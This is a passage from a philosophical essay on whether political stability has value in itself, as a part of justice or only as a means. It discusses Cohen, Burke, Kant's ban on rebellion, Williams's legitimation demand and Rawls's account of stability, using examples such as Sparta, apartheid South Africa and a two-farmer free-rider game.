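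Quigley's own theory does better here. He argues that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, that breaking these attachments is painful, and that a person who never accepts what they have will not be content. Because attachments fade slowly, there can be reason to restore an order soon after it falls, but much less reason a century later. But this makes the value of stability almost instrumental, since it depends on sparing people pain and helping them to be content. It also depends on whose attachments count, since masters may be deeply attached to an order that their slaves would be glad to see destroyed.

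Cohen was aware of this danger, and his conservatism did not extend to injustice. He wanted to conserve things with intrinsic value, and he held that injustice has none and is bad in itself. He could therefore want to keep a cathedral that serfs had built while wanting serfdom abolished at once. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it means that his argument gives no reason to preserve a stable tyranny insofar as it is a tyranny.

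Bader asks why existence should strengthen the case only for good things. If an existing good deserves extra protection, perhaps an existing evil deserves extra hostility. Suppose a tyranny rates −10, and its existence lowers that to −13. A regime rated −12 would then count as an improvement, because it does not exist yet. Once it exists, it rates −15, and revolutionaries may replace it with one rated −14. Each change would make the country worse, though the revolutionaries would believe they had improved it. Cohen can avoid this result by giving existing evils no extra weight, but he must then explain why goods and evils differ.

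### Burke, Oakeshott and inherited institutions

Cohen's main examples are things such as statues and colleges. Political conservatives have usually had laws and customs in mind, and they often defend these by pointing to their effects. Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that inherited institutions contain the experience of many generations, and that any one person's stock of reason is small by comparison. This is a reason to distrust one's own plans for replacing them, but it would carry no weight if one knew the plans were better. Burke also thought that a state without some means of change had no means of conserving itself. His description of society as a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born is harder to reduce to effects, because it suggests that people wrong their partners when they pull down what they inherited, even if they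 gain by it.

In his 1956 essay "On Being Conservative", the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott described conservatism as a disposition to enjoy what is present and to prefer the familiar to the unknown. He said it would be weak or absent in people whose present offered little to use or enjoy. The disposition therefore gives people a reason to keep an order they are content with, but not one that makes them miserable.

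Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, makes a related criticism of theories that defend the status quo on the ground that people value it. People's aims conflict, so they value the same institution differently, and such theories cannot give everyone a reason to keep it. Drawing on Burke, he argues instead that order is a basic good for all human beings. People are born with few instincts and learn how to live from institutions, so they have an interest in those institutions containing accurate information about the world. Bushnell calls order intrinsically valuable for this reason, and instrumentally valuable because the same information helps people do whatever they want to do. But his argument for intrinsic value seems to treat order as a precondition, since it values order because people cannot develop properly without it.

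Some conservatives would reject the whole project. O'Hara argues in *What Conservatives Value* that conservatives cannot share one set of substantive values, because each typically inherits values from a particular culture.

Bushnell also counts institutions as orderly only if everyone subject to them benefits to at least some extent. Pablo Escobar's drug cartel ran well by its own rules, he says, but it was plainly bad for Colombian society, and a tradition of torture does not qualify because people under torture do not flourish. Bushnell, like Cohen and El Amine's Confucians, requires that the thing to be conserved have some goodness, so none of them has to say that a durable tyranny is good in itself.

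### Four orders compared

The claim that stability is good in any political order therefore needs its own test. We can compare four imaginary orders, each of which keeps the peace while it lasts. Two are just and two are unjust. One of each kind lasts three centuries because it recovers from every shock. The other two collapse without bloodshed after ten years, and their people then live under a government that is neither very just nor very unjust. The table assumes that justice matters too, whatever kind of value stability has.

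| View of stability | Does lasting count in favour of a just order? | Does lasting count in favour of an unjust order? | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional final value | Yes, as an end | Yes, as an end | Just and lasting; below it, the weight of stability decides |
| Conditional final value | Yes, as an end | No | Just and lasting; just and brief; unjust and brief; unjust and lasting |
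| Instrumental value | Yes, because people enjoy justice for longer | Only if its fall would bring something worse | As for conditional value, unless something worse would follow |

All three views rank the lasting just order first, so praise for the stability of a good constitution does not support one over the others. They disagree about lasting injustice. On the unconditional view, the unjust order's three centuries count against it because of the injustice and in its favour because of the stability. This order still comes last if stability has little weight, but if stability has a great deal, a lasting tyranny could rank above a just republic that fell after ten years.

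The conditional and instrumental rankings agree only because a tolerable government follows each collapse. If civil war followed instead, Hobbes would prefer the lasting tyranny to either of the brief orders. A defender of conditional value might agree, since she can want peace as well as justice, but she would value the tyranny's stability only as a means. Historical evidence is needed to determine how often a regime's fall leads to something worse.

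Ancient Sparta is an example of a lasting unjust order. Thucydides, the Athenian historian, wrote that the Spartans had kept the same constitution for a little over four hundred years, and later Greek writers admired them for it. Their way of life depended on the helots, a subject population who farmed the land and handed over part of the harvest. According to Plutarch, who cites Aristotle, Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that citizens could kill them without religious guilt. Thucydides also reports that the Spartans once invited the helots to choose their bravest men, crowned about two thousand of them as if to set them free, and then secretly killed them.

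Sparta was also stable, and not merely through luck. In about 464 BC an earthquake wrecked the city, and the helots of Messenia, the region to its west, revolted. The Spartans took years to defeat them and relied partly on allies to restore order, but the old arrangements then resumed and lasted roughly another century. The Thebans freed the Messenians in 369 BC, after defeating Sparta in battle.

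If stability has unconditional value, Sparta's recovery from the revolt was good in one respect, regardless of what it did for anyone. Defenders of the conditional view can deny that it was good as an end at all. An instrumentalist would judge the recovery by what it secured and for whom. It secured the citizens' leisure and their army, but it also kept the helots in servitude for another century, though a longer war might have killed many of them.

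Martin Luther King Jr. treated order as a means to justice. In April 1963 he was in jail in Birmingham, Alabama, for marching against racial segregation, and eight white clergymen had called the demonstrations unwise and untimely. King replied in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that the white moderate preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to a positive peace, which is the presence of justice. Law and order exist to establish justice, he wrote, and when they fail to do so they become dams that hold back social progress. He also said the demonstrators had only brought existing tension to the surface, which suggests that the city's earlier calm was a poor measure of its stability.

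King's contrast doesn't refute the unconditional view. Someone could agree that positive peace is much better than negative peace, and that the moderates were wrong to prefer the lesser good, and still think negative peace is worth something.

### Stability as one value among several

The best reply open to a defender of unconditional value is that stability always counts for something, but other things can outweigh it, as they plainly did in Sparta and Birmingham. Many values work like this. A promise to meet a friend for lunch still counts for something when a person breaks it to take a stranger to hospital. Cohen took a similar position on conserving valuable things. Harry (2007) reports in *The Truth in Conservatism* that Cohen asked his readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour his conservative truth when it conflicted with other truths.

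If those who value stability for its own sake don't say how much weight it has, their view is compatible with any verdict. When someone condemns a stable tyranny, they can reply that other things outweighed its stability. That reply has content only if stability makes a difference in some cases, which is best tested by comparing two cases that differ only in stability.

The earlier comparison can also be made between two tyrannies that differ only in whether they would have recovered from a shock that never came. If stability has unconditional final value, the more resilient tyranny was slightly better. On the instrumental view neither was better, because the extra resilience secured nothing. It is hard to find anything to admire in the more resilient tyranny, and some people may think it worse.

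Someone might answer differently for a pair of just societies, judging that resilience improves a just society but not a tyranny. That intuition fits the view that stability has conditional value, and neither of the rival views. However, what people know of real shocks and the disorder that follows can easily influence their judgment.

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, devised a case that removes some of this interference. In the first of two histories, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain date, when it is destroyed. In the second, it comes into existence on that date and lasts forever. Past and future are both endless, so the thing exists for equally long in both histories, but it is destroyed only in the first. O'Brien thinks that a preference for the second history would support Cohen. Quigley is not convinced that this explains much, since someone who considers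 the two histories equally good does not seem unreasonable.

Most people would surely rather that a tyranny had ended than that it had just begun and would never end, which seems to be the reverse of their preference about valuable things. Someone who thinks stability is always valuable in itself can reply that the end of the tyranny is still a small loss, which people overlook because they are relieved that the oppression is over. She would then need to give some evidence of that loss.

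Cohen's argument relies on regret as one possible sign that stability has value as an end. A person who breaks a lunch promise for a good reason usually still owes the friend an apology. If Sparta's stability had value as an end, there should likewise have been something to regret in its fall, even for someone with no estate in Messenia and no fear of what would come next. People do mourn songs, festivals and skills that disappear with bad regimes. But these things are valuable themselves and might have survived under a better government, so regretting their loss does not show that the regime's stability was worth anything.

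Even a clear intuition in favour of stability would not settle the question, because instrumentalists can explain it another way. Stability usually brings safety, so people may learn to approve of it and go on approving where it brings none, as a miser comes to love money for its own sake. Psychologists have also found that people tend to prefer an existing arrangement simply because it exists. If people switched their approval to a new order soon after it replaced the old one, familiarity would be the likely cause. The intuition would be much harder to explain away if people still counted an unjust order's stability in its favour when they had never lived under that order and knew that its stability had protected nobody.

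## Kant and Williams: order as part of justice or as its precondition

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797; translated by William Hastie in *The Philosophy of Law*, 1887), Immanuel Kant argued that people who live side by side ought to share a system of public law even if they would never come to blows without one. Hobbes had argued from what people do when nobody can stop them. Kant's reason was that without public law, each person may act on his own view of what is just, and nobody has the authority to settle the matter when two views conflict. He concluded that a lawful condition, in which public laws, courts and enforcement hold for everyone, is part of justice. Bernard Williams, writing almost two centuries later, thought that order comes before justice and makes it possible to ask what justice requires.

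### Provisional rights

Kant held that everyone has an innate right to freedom, meaning independence from other people's choices as far as this is compatible with everyone else having the same freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he also held that everyone has a duty to enter a civil condition "in order to realize and preserve that freedom".

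The need for a civil condition is clearest with property. Suppose a farmer fences a field in a place with no government. By calling the field hers, she tells everyone else that they must stay off it. But her neighbours are her equals, so her decision alone cannot give them a duty. Neither she nor they have to respect the other's fields without assurance that the other will do the same. If she and a neighbour disagree about the boundary, each may act on their own judgment, because no judge can bind them both.

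Kant thought that only a common will with the power to enforce its laws could remove these difficulties. Until such a will exists, the farmer may defend the field, and may even press her neighbours to join her under common laws, but her right to it is provisional rather than conclusive. Kant described this situation as one without justice, though not necessarily an unjust one, since the neighbours may all behave well.

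So people who cannot avoid each other have a duty to establish public law. *The Postulate of Public Right* (Capps and Rivers, 2024) emphasises that Kant treated this claim as a postulate and required a civil condition with a definite constitutional form.

For Kant, living under common laws is part of what it is to have a conclusive right to the field, so his view belongs under constitutive value. The phrase "in order to" makes law sound like a means, as a fence is a means of keeping people out, but nothing could replace the court in the way that guards could replace a fence. Even if the farmer hired enough guards to deter everybody and held the field in perfect safety, she would have no claim that her neighbours were bound to accept.

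The argument is more convincing for property and contracts than for people's bodies. Someone who murders a hermit on a remote island does him an injustice, even if no court exists. Kant could agree, because he thought the right to freedom was innate and needed no act to establish it. But then public law is only part of justice, and some of the worst injustices don't depend on it.

### Why subjects may not rebel

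Kant's prohibition of rebellion follows from this account of rights. The argument has five steps:

1. People can have conclusive rights against one another only in a lawful condition.
2. A lawful condition requires a supreme authority that can settle disputes about rights.
3. Rebels who act without legal permission use force on their own private judgment, which is what the lawful condition exists to end.
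4. The law cannot give them permission, because it would then provide that the supreme authority is not supreme. Someone would also have to judge between the people and the ruler, and the people would be judging their own case.
5. Rebels therefore destroy the only condition in which anyone has conclusive rights, and they do this to all their fellow citizens, including those who never agreed to it.

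The fourth step resembles Hobbes's regress of judges. But Kant's argument, unlike Hobbes's, doesn't depend on how likely rebellion is to end in civil war. Kant thought rebellion was wrong even when the ruler had abused his power unbearably and the rebels were likely to win.

Kant still allowed subjects to appeal to the sovereign through "the Liberty of the Press", and he expected public criticism to lead to reform. He also thought a parliament could refuse a government's demands. Some readers have found a right to overthrow governments in his remark that people ought to obey God rather than men. Beck, in *Kant and the Right of Revolution*, replies that the passage permits only passive disobedience, and only when the law commands something evil in itself.

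Kant added that if a revolution succeeds, subjects must obey the new government, however it came to power. He valued the existence of a lawful condition, which one constitution can provide as well as another. If he had valued the old order for its own sake, he would hardly have told subjects to obey its replacement. His concern for a lawful condition also helps explain his sympathy for the French Revolution. Maliks (2023), in *Kant and the French Revolution*, finds that Kant distinguished a legitimate political transition from anarchic popular rebellion. Kant thought that Louis XVI had handed sovereignty to the people's representatives when he called on them to deal with the state's debts, so their taking power was not a rebellion.

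The first four steps support the conclusion that nobody can have a *legal* right to rebel. They do not show that rebellion is always morally wrong, and Korsgaard has argued that a good person may sometimes rebel even though no law could authorise it. The fifth step is meant to show that rebellion is always wrong, but it assumes that law lapses whenever a government falls. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in a single day, with few deaths. The next two years were turbulent, but it is hard to believe that people in Portugal stopped owning their houses when the government fell.

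### Murderous regimes

Kant's argument seems to condemn the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. Many people would take that as a refutation.

Arthur Ripstein, in his study of Kant, *Force and Freedom* (2009), replies that the prohibition does not cover such a regime. In his lectures on anthropology, Kant defined anarchy as law and freedom without force, despotism as law and force without freedom, barbarism as force without law or freedom, and a republic as all three together. Subjects of a despot live under law, though bad law, and must try to reform it. Ripstein classes a regime that organises mass murder as barbarism. It may have a working administration, but it has no lawful condition for rebels to destroy, and the people who fight it are trying to create one.

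There is some evidence that Kant would have accepted this. In an unpublished note that Beck cites, Kant makes an exception to the prohibition for cases that cannot arise in a civil union. He seems to have thought that rulers could do things that no longer counted as governing.

Ripstein's reply avoids the worst implication of Kant's view, but somebody has to decide whether a regime is despotic or barbaric, and if subjects decide for themselves, they are again relying on private judgment. Despotism and barbarism can also exist together. Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish lawyer who practised in Berlin until 1938, called Nazi Germany a "dual state", in which courts went on enforcing ordinary contracts while the police did whatever they liked to the regime's chosen enemies. A Kantian can reply that a condition is lawful only if law holds for everyone who lives side by side. By that standard, however,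 every society with slaves was barbaric, and Kant's prohibition would apply to far fewer governments than he intended.

### Rights that could vanish tomorrow

If assurance is part of having a right, it matters whether the assurance will last. In discussing Cohen's criticisms of Rawls, Japa Pallikkathayil sets out a Kantian account of justice that develops this idea. On her account, a just order that could vanish at any time is defective even while it lasts.

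A country could have fair laws and honest courts, but generals who would seize power after one bad harvest. Even if the harvests have been good and nobody has yet been wronged, whether a farmer keeps the field she has registered title to would depend on what the generals choose to do. She would therefore lack the assurance that a conclusive right requires.

This lets the Kantian answer the earlier comparison of two societies that differ only in resilience. The people in the more resilient society have something the others lack, even though the same things happen to both groups. On this view, stability is part of justice and not merely a way of making justice last longer.

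No government can offer complete assurance, since an asteroid could destroy any of them. A Kantian could reply that freedom is independence from other people's choices, so a general waiting to seize power makes people less free but an asteroid does not. This narrows the problem to threats from other people, but a Kantian still has to say how unlikely a coup must be before rights are secure enough.

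Pallikkathayil also argues that force alone cannot supply the assurance. Police can restrain citizens, but someone must restrain the legislators who make the law and the judges who apply it. If other officials do this by force, someone must restrain them too. Hobbes raised the same problem about the army, but he wanted loyal soldiers because they made the sovereign safer. For Pallikkathayil, powerful people's willingness to stay within the law is part of what secures everyone's rights.

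Officials can restrain one another in a circle, since judges can strike down laws, legislators can impeach judges, and voters can dismiss legislators. Ambition may be enough to keep them in check, but only if people accept the result when a court or an election goes against them. An impeached judge leaves office because the clerks and guards stop treating him as a judge. They might do so from habit, or because they expect everyone else to do the same. Pallikkathayil's argument therefore shows that stability needs something besides force, but it doesn't by itself show that officials must have a sense of justice.

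### Williams's first political question

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, rejected what he called political moralism, the idea that political philosophy is a kind of applied morality. His examples were utilitarianism and Rawls, and he joked about people who see themselves as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", telling past societies about their failings.

Williams began instead with what he called the first political question, which is how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". It comes first because a society must solve it before it can solve, or even pose, any other political question. People in a town under shellfire cannot usefully debate who should pay for its schools. But Williams thought that the first question needs a solution all the time, and that what counts as a solution changes with historical circumstances.

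A state must solve this problem to be legitimate, but solving it is not enough. Williams thought that Hobbes had treated it as enough because Hobbes believed that only one kind of government could keep the peace. Yet even Hobbes wanted the state to save people from terror, and a state that terrorises its subjects recreates the problem it was meant to solve.

Williams therefore added the basic legitimation demand, which requires a state to offer each of its subjects a justification of its power. He defined a subject as anyone the state may, by its own standards, rightfully coerce. The demand arises when one party coerces another and also claims that the other would be wrong to fight back, a claim that a tax inspector makes and a robber does not.

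Superior force cannot meet the demand, because power does not justify itself. Subjects' acceptance of a justification does not help either if the power being justified produced that acceptance, though Williams admitted that it is often hard to tell when this has happened. He did not require everyone to agree. *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand* (Hall, 2015) quotes his remark that there may always be anarchists, bandits or "utterly unreasonable people", and that those satisfied should include "a substantial number" of the people.

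The standard also varies with time and place. Williams thought it silly to call all non-liberal states of the past illegitimate, since their justifications may have made sense to the people who lived in them. But he argued that modern people have seen through the myths that justified hierarchy, so only a broadly liberal state can now meet the demand.

### A state that kept order: apartheid South Africa

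South Africa under apartheid, the racial rule that began in 1948, shows how a state can answer the first question and fail the legitimation demand. For four decades the government collected taxes, ran courts and kept the economy going. In 1960 the police killed 69 people at Sharpeville during a protest against the pass laws, which controlled where black people could live and work. Strikes and marches followed, but the government banned the main opposition movements and soon regained control. It had answered the first question well enough for ordinary politics to continue, though far better for white people than for the majority.

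It also claimed authority over that majority. Officials charged black South Africans with crimes, tried them in court and told them that resistance was wrong, rather than treating them as a foreign army. At his trial in Pretoria in October 1962, Nelson Mandela replied that he was not legally or morally bound by the laws of a parliament in which he had no representation.

The state could offer him no justification that met the demand. Williams held that every racist justification is either false or irrelevant by everyone's standards. Hall concludes that white South Africans who sincerely believed the official justification had a political relationship with their rulers, but that the state was illegitimate because that justification made no sense to the vast majority of its subjects.

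In the 1970s South Africa's government tried to turn black South Africans into foreigners by making them citizens of nominally independent "homelands". If it had given up its claim to their obedience, the demand for a justification would no longer have applied. But it kept arresting them for breaking its laws, so the demand still applied.

### Does morality come back in?

Sleat objects in *B Williams and the Possibility of Realist Political Theory* that Williams needs the moral premise he claimed to do without, that each person matters. Sleat argues that this premise must be the reason a state has to justify itself to each subject.

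Hall replies that the demand comes from the claim to authority. Officials who tell people to obey because they ought to imply that there is a reason to obey, and they come close to contradicting themselves if they refuse to give one. They owe a justification to everyone from whom they expect allegiance, and this requires no prior belief in human equality. Voinea, in *A Realist Critique of Moralism in Politics*, likewise thinks the objection rests on a misreading.

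Hall's reading fits what Williams wrote about the helots. The Spartans openly declared war on the helots, so they claimed no authority over them and owed them no justification of this kind. On Hall's interpretation, Sparta could even have been legitimate in relation to its own citizens. This makes Williams's theory consistent, but it also lets a state escape the legitimation demand by treating part of its population as enemies. Williams said that slavery like the helots' surely violates rights, and that explaining why would take a longer account. His condemnation of Sparta seems to need a moral premise, even if the legitimation demand may not.

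Charles Larmore objects that even if officials owe people a justification, something has to determine which justifications are good enough. He thinks this must be an idea of the just use of force that is valid before any state exists. Hall answers that Williams never denied that judging a justification good enough is a normative judgment. For Hall, the judgment is about whether an order is acceptable to people who have to live with others who disagree with them, and someone can find a government acceptable without thinking it just.

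Hall is right that the two standards differ, and most citizens apply the lower one most of the time. But it is hard to see how Mandela could have rejected the case for white rule without relying on moral beliefs. *Playing Kant at the Court of King Arthur* makes the related argument that any explanation of why it is good to escape chaos must mention ends beyond order or become a defence of brute force, and that those ends may give people reasons to resist the order they have. So if order matters because it brings safety and trust, people who get neither from it have a reason to oppose it.

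### Parts, preconditions and ends

Kant treats political order as part of justice, in the way that rules are part of chess and there would be no game without them. Williams treats order as a precondition that justice continues to need, much as chess players need light to see the board throughout a game. Order might still be valued for its own sake on this second view, just as someone might enjoy the light when nobody is playing.

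If order is an end, it is worth having even when it brings nothing else. If it is part of justice, people who lack order lack part of justice. If it is a precondition for justice, people cannot pursue justice without it, and unlike an ordinary means, it has no substitute. But having order then gives them only the opportunity to pursue justice, not any part of justice itself.

These distinctions matter most when an order is stable but unjust. A follower of Kant would say that a lawful despotism already contains a part of justice, so its subjects should reform it rather than destroy it. Williams need not find any justice in it, but he could still value the opportunity it gives. In a footnote he remarks that people are already lucky if they have even a modus vivendi, a peace that each side keeps only while it can't get better terms. The opportunity is worth much less, though, if the rulers use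 the order to stop anyone from asking whether their power is legitimate.

South Africa's rulers did this for a long time but eventually stopped. In December 1993 the apartheid parliament passed an interim constitution, under which people of all races voted together for the first time the following April. Kant could have approved of that step as reform by the existing authority. He would have condemned the armed struggle that preceded it, even if the government would not have negotiated otherwise.

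## Rawls: the stability of just principles

Rawls wanted to know whether a society that had become just would stay just. He meant the stability of a set of principles, not of a ruler's hold on power or a form of government. Weithman (2023), in *Stability and equilibrium in political liberalism*, describes two threats to present-day democracies that illustrate the difference. In the first, a president takes over powers that the constitution gives to the legislature. In the second, the constitution survives, but voters elect people who restrict the vote, neglect the poor and appoint judges hostile to basic rights. Rawls's theory bears mainly on the second threat, in which the society stops living by its principles even though no government falls.

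Rawls had in mind his own principles, under which everyone should have the same basic liberties, and people with similar talents and ambitions should have similar chances whatever their class. Inequalities of wealth are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. He called the whole conception "justice as fairness" and argued that people would choose it in the "original position". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes this as a thought experiment in which the parties know a great deal about human affairs in general but nothing about the particular people they represent.

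People may break an agreement even if it was rational to make it. In the last part of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls therefore imagines a well-ordered society, where institutions satisfy his principles of justice and everyone accepts those principles and knows that others do too. He argues that people who grow up there would acquire a sense of justice and be glad to have it.

### How people come to care about justice

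Rawls sets out three psychological laws, one for each stage of moral development. According to the first, children come to love their parents when their parents love them and plainly show it by caring for their good. The second law concerns associations such as schools and teams. If the rules are just and everyone knows it, members who have already formed attachments at home come to like and trust the others as they see them doing their part. The third law concerns society as a whole. People who have formed these attachments, and who see that just institutions benefit them and those they care about, come to want to uphold the principles behind those institutions, even towards strangers.

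All three laws describe reciprocity, a tendency to answer in kind, and there is some evidence for it. In an experiment that Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published in 2001, about half of a group of Swiss students contributed more to a common fund when the others contributed more. However, about a third contributed nothing whatever the others did. Rawls could reply that these students had not grown up in a well-ordered society. But nobody has, which is why Klosko (2015), in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy*, thinks the burden of proof lies on Rawls. Rawls himself called his psychology "rather speculative".

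### Why utilitarianism might be less stable

Rawls used these laws to compare justice as fairness with utilitarianism, which tells a society to maximise total or average well-being. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and must choose between two policies. One gives each group 10 units of well-being, and the other gives 18 to the first group and 4 to the second. A utilitarian chooses the unequal policy because it produces more well-being in total, 22 units rather than 20. The second group can see that society made them worse off so that others could gain more. By the third law, they have little reason to become attached to its institutions. Supporting those institutions would take unusual benevolence, which Rawls doubted many people have.

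A utilitarian can answer that resentment is itself a loss of well-being. If resentment of the unequal policy reduced well-being by 3 units, that policy's total would fall to 19 and the equal policy would have the higher total. But everyone in a well-ordered society knows its principles, so the second group would still know that they could lose their equal treatment if the others stood to gain more.

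The comparison is closer with what Rawls later called "restricted utility", which keeps his basic liberties and guarantees everyone a minimum income, but otherwise aims at the highest average. The guarantee removes the disasters that made ordinary utilitarianism so risky. In *Stability: Political and Conception* (2015), Klosko notes that Rawls's case against this rival relies much more heavily on stability. He objects that Rawls seems to assume, without argument, that people in other kinds of society would always pursue their own interests. Existing democracies don't satisfy the difference principle, yet most of their citizens cooperate most of the time. Klosko argues that if restricted utility would be nearly as stable, a small gain in stability is a poor reason to give up higher average incomes.

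### The free-rider problem

Even a society that benefits everyone has to deal with people who take the benefits without doing their part. Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, share the work of clearing a ditch. The table shows Ann's payoffs, and Ben faces the same ones.

| | Ben complies | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann complies | 3 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 5 | 1 |

Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben does. If he cooperates, she gets 5 instead of 3, and if he defects, she gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true of Ben, so they both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Rawls saw this prisoner's dilemma, generalised to a whole society, as a threat to the stability of justice.

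Now suppose both farmers have a sense of justice, and the guilt of cheating someone who complies lowers their payoff by 3. Ann would then get only 2 by defecting while Ben complies, so she does better by complying too. Mutual compliance is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither farmer can do better by changing only their own choice.

But mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If Ben defects, Ann gets 1 by defecting and 0 by complying, and she feels no guilt because she isn't cheating a complier. A sense of justice therefore leaves unsolved what Rawls called the assurance problem, in which each person's willingness to do their part depends on expecting the others to do theirs. If Ann thinks Ben will comply with probability *p*, complying is worth 3*p* to her and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so she should comply only if *p* is more than one half. More generally, if guilt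 lowers her payoff by *c*, and *c* is greater than 2, *p* must be more than 1/(*c* − 1). Raising *c* to 4 lowers the required probability to one third, but no finite *c* lowers it to zero.

Penalties can supply the missing assurance. Unlike guilt, a fine also falls on people who defect against other defectors. A fine on its own must exceed 2 to stop Ann from cheating Ben when he complies, but if both farmers have a sense of justice, any fine above 1 makes complying the better choice whatever the other does. This fits Rawls's view that even a well-ordered society needs penalties, mainly so that citizens can trust one another, and that the state would seldom have to impose them.

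### Why keep a conscience?

Ann might still regard her conscience as a handicap, because if she could get rid of it without Ben noticing, she could take the 5. Rawls answers with the congruence argument, which is meant to show that being just would be part of each citizen's own good. He claims that people in a well-ordered society would treat their sense of justice as regulative, meaning they would rule out unjust acts altogether rather than weigh the gains each time. He calls this each person's "best reply to the similar plans of his associates".

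Manolatos (2018), in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*, lists four desires on which the argument relies: to express one's nature as a free and equal rational being, to take part in forms of social life that draw on one's own and other people's talents, to avoid the strain of hypocrisy, and to keep ties of friendship, which a habit of cheating would put at risk. The desire to express this nature matters most, because it explains why justice must have priority. Someone who acts justly only when it benefits them lets circumstances decide, and so does not express this nature.

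If the argument succeeds, citizens keep their society just through their own free choices, without needing the kind of sovereign Hobbes wanted. Each has reason to go on doing so as long as the others do.

Manolatos argues that this still leaves the danger of envy. Unlike a free rider, who wants more for himself, an envious person may accept less to bring someone else down. If Ann has 3 and Ben has 9, she might prefer that they both had 2, and no assurance that Ben will comply would change her mind. Rawls replied that people would base their self-respect on their equal status as citizens, so differences in wealth would hurt less. They would also know that the advantages of the rich benefited the poor. This is plausible for moderate inequalities, but the difference principle sets no upper limit on inequality. It would permit a change that gave the richest a thousand times as much as it gave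 the worst-off, as long as no alternative would help the worst-off more.

### What reasonable disagreement does to the argument

Rawls came to think that his account of stability contradicted the rest of his theory, and he revised it in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He kept the account of how people acquire a sense of justice. The problem was the congruence argument, which assumed that all citizens would value expressing their nature as free and equal rational beings.

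Free institutions make such agreement unlikely, because people who can think and worship as they like reach different conclusions about how to live. Rawls accepted that they could do so without being unreasonable. A Calvinist may keep the law scrupulously because God commands it, and a Buddhist may think attachment to the self is a mistake. Neither has to care about expressing a rational nature. The liberties that Rawls's principles protect therefore undermine the shared ideal that was supposed to keep his society just.

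Rawls's new proposal was that citizens could support the same political principles from within their different religious and philosophical doctrines. He called this an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a modus vivendi, which depends on the balance of power.

Rawls's example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither side could win. In 1598, after decades of religious war, Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which gave Protestants limited rights of worship and let them keep garrisons in fortified towns. The crown captured La Rochelle, their main stronghold, in 1628 and soon took away their other fortresses. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685.

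An overlapping consensus would survive such a change in the balance of power. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that religious freedom is founded on the dignity of the human person. A Catholic who accepts this has a reason to tolerate Protestants even where Catholics are a large majority. A Protestant might hold the same principle on other grounds, and neither side is waiting for a chance to abandon it.

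Rawls thought a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus. Most people's doctrines are loose enough that they can come to value a just constitution without connecting it to the rest of what they believe. Where people do see a conflict, he conjectured, they may gradually adjust their doctrines to fit a successful constitution. The Catholic case fits this conjecture, but the change took centuries, and Weithman notes that Rawls gave only the barest arguments for it. Chow, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, adds that an overlapping consensus does not justify giving political values priority over others, since a believer may value toleration and still think saving souls matters more.

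### Stability for the right reasons

Rawls wanted what he called "stability for the right reasons". A society has it when citizens support its principles out of a sense of justice, rather than because they fear punishment or cannot get a better bargain.

The value of this kind of stability is easiest to judge by comparing two countries that have both tolerated religious minorities for a century. In one, each church would persecute the others if it could, but none has ever been strong enough. In the other, believers accept toleration as right. If stability is valuable only for its results, the second country's only advantage is that its toleration would have survived a shift in power, which never came. Rawls clearly thought it had a further advantage, because its citizens treated one another as equals, whereas power alone governed relations between the churches in the first country.

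But the citizens' allegiance may be what has final value here, with stability as one of its effects. Klosko also doubts that Rawls was entitled to value this allegiance as an end. He thinks that praising free compliance as an expression of autonomy relies on the kind of contested moral doctrine that *Political Liberalism* was supposed to avoid. Rawls's best reply is that he needs only political autonomy, the good of living as an equal citizen under laws that one can accept. A Calvinist can value that without thinking that people make the moral law. Whether political autonomy justifies the importance Rawls gave to stability for the right reasons is still an open question. *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* (2026), a chapter of an Oxford handbook on Rawls, is the most recent work to address it.

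### Conscience and punishment in actual democracies

Weithman argued that Rawls showed how a liberal democracy could be stable without relying on force alone. Klosko replies that this offers a false choice between a well-ordered society with inherent stability and a dictatorship with imposed stability, because actual democracies combine both kinds of stability. He cites estimates of voluntary tax compliance, which were 83.1 per cent in the United States in 2006, about 78 per cent in Britain in 2003 and about 62 per cent in Italy in 2002. Most people pay voluntarily, but too few for a state to do without enforcement.

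These figures are weak evidence about motives. The American rate measures the share of tax that people pay on time without enforcement action, including tax that employers deduct from wages. The Internal Revenue Service has estimated that Americans misreport only about 1 per cent of their wages, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports to the agency. So the risk of detection matters a great deal, even to people who count as paying voluntarily, and this supports Klosko's main point better than his own figures do.

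The example of the farmers' ditch also supports Rawls. Any fine above 1 secures compliance if both farmers have a sense of justice, but a fine of 1.5 would fail without one, because Ann could still get 3.5 by cheating Ben. The fine and the sense of justice work only together, so it would be pointless to credit just one of them with keeping the ditch clear. But the example also shows why Rawls thought the difference between them important, since penalties can be milder when more people have a sense of justice.

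Weithman responded that Rawls was concerned with the stability of conceptions of justice, not of regimes. Klosko agrees that this was usually true, but he points out that *A Theory of Justice* also requires schemes of social cooperation to be stable. He is less convincing when he says that liberal democracies have faced almost no illegal political opposition since 1945, apart from Northern Ireland. France is one of his examples, but a revolt by its army in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958.

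### A few people who will not comply

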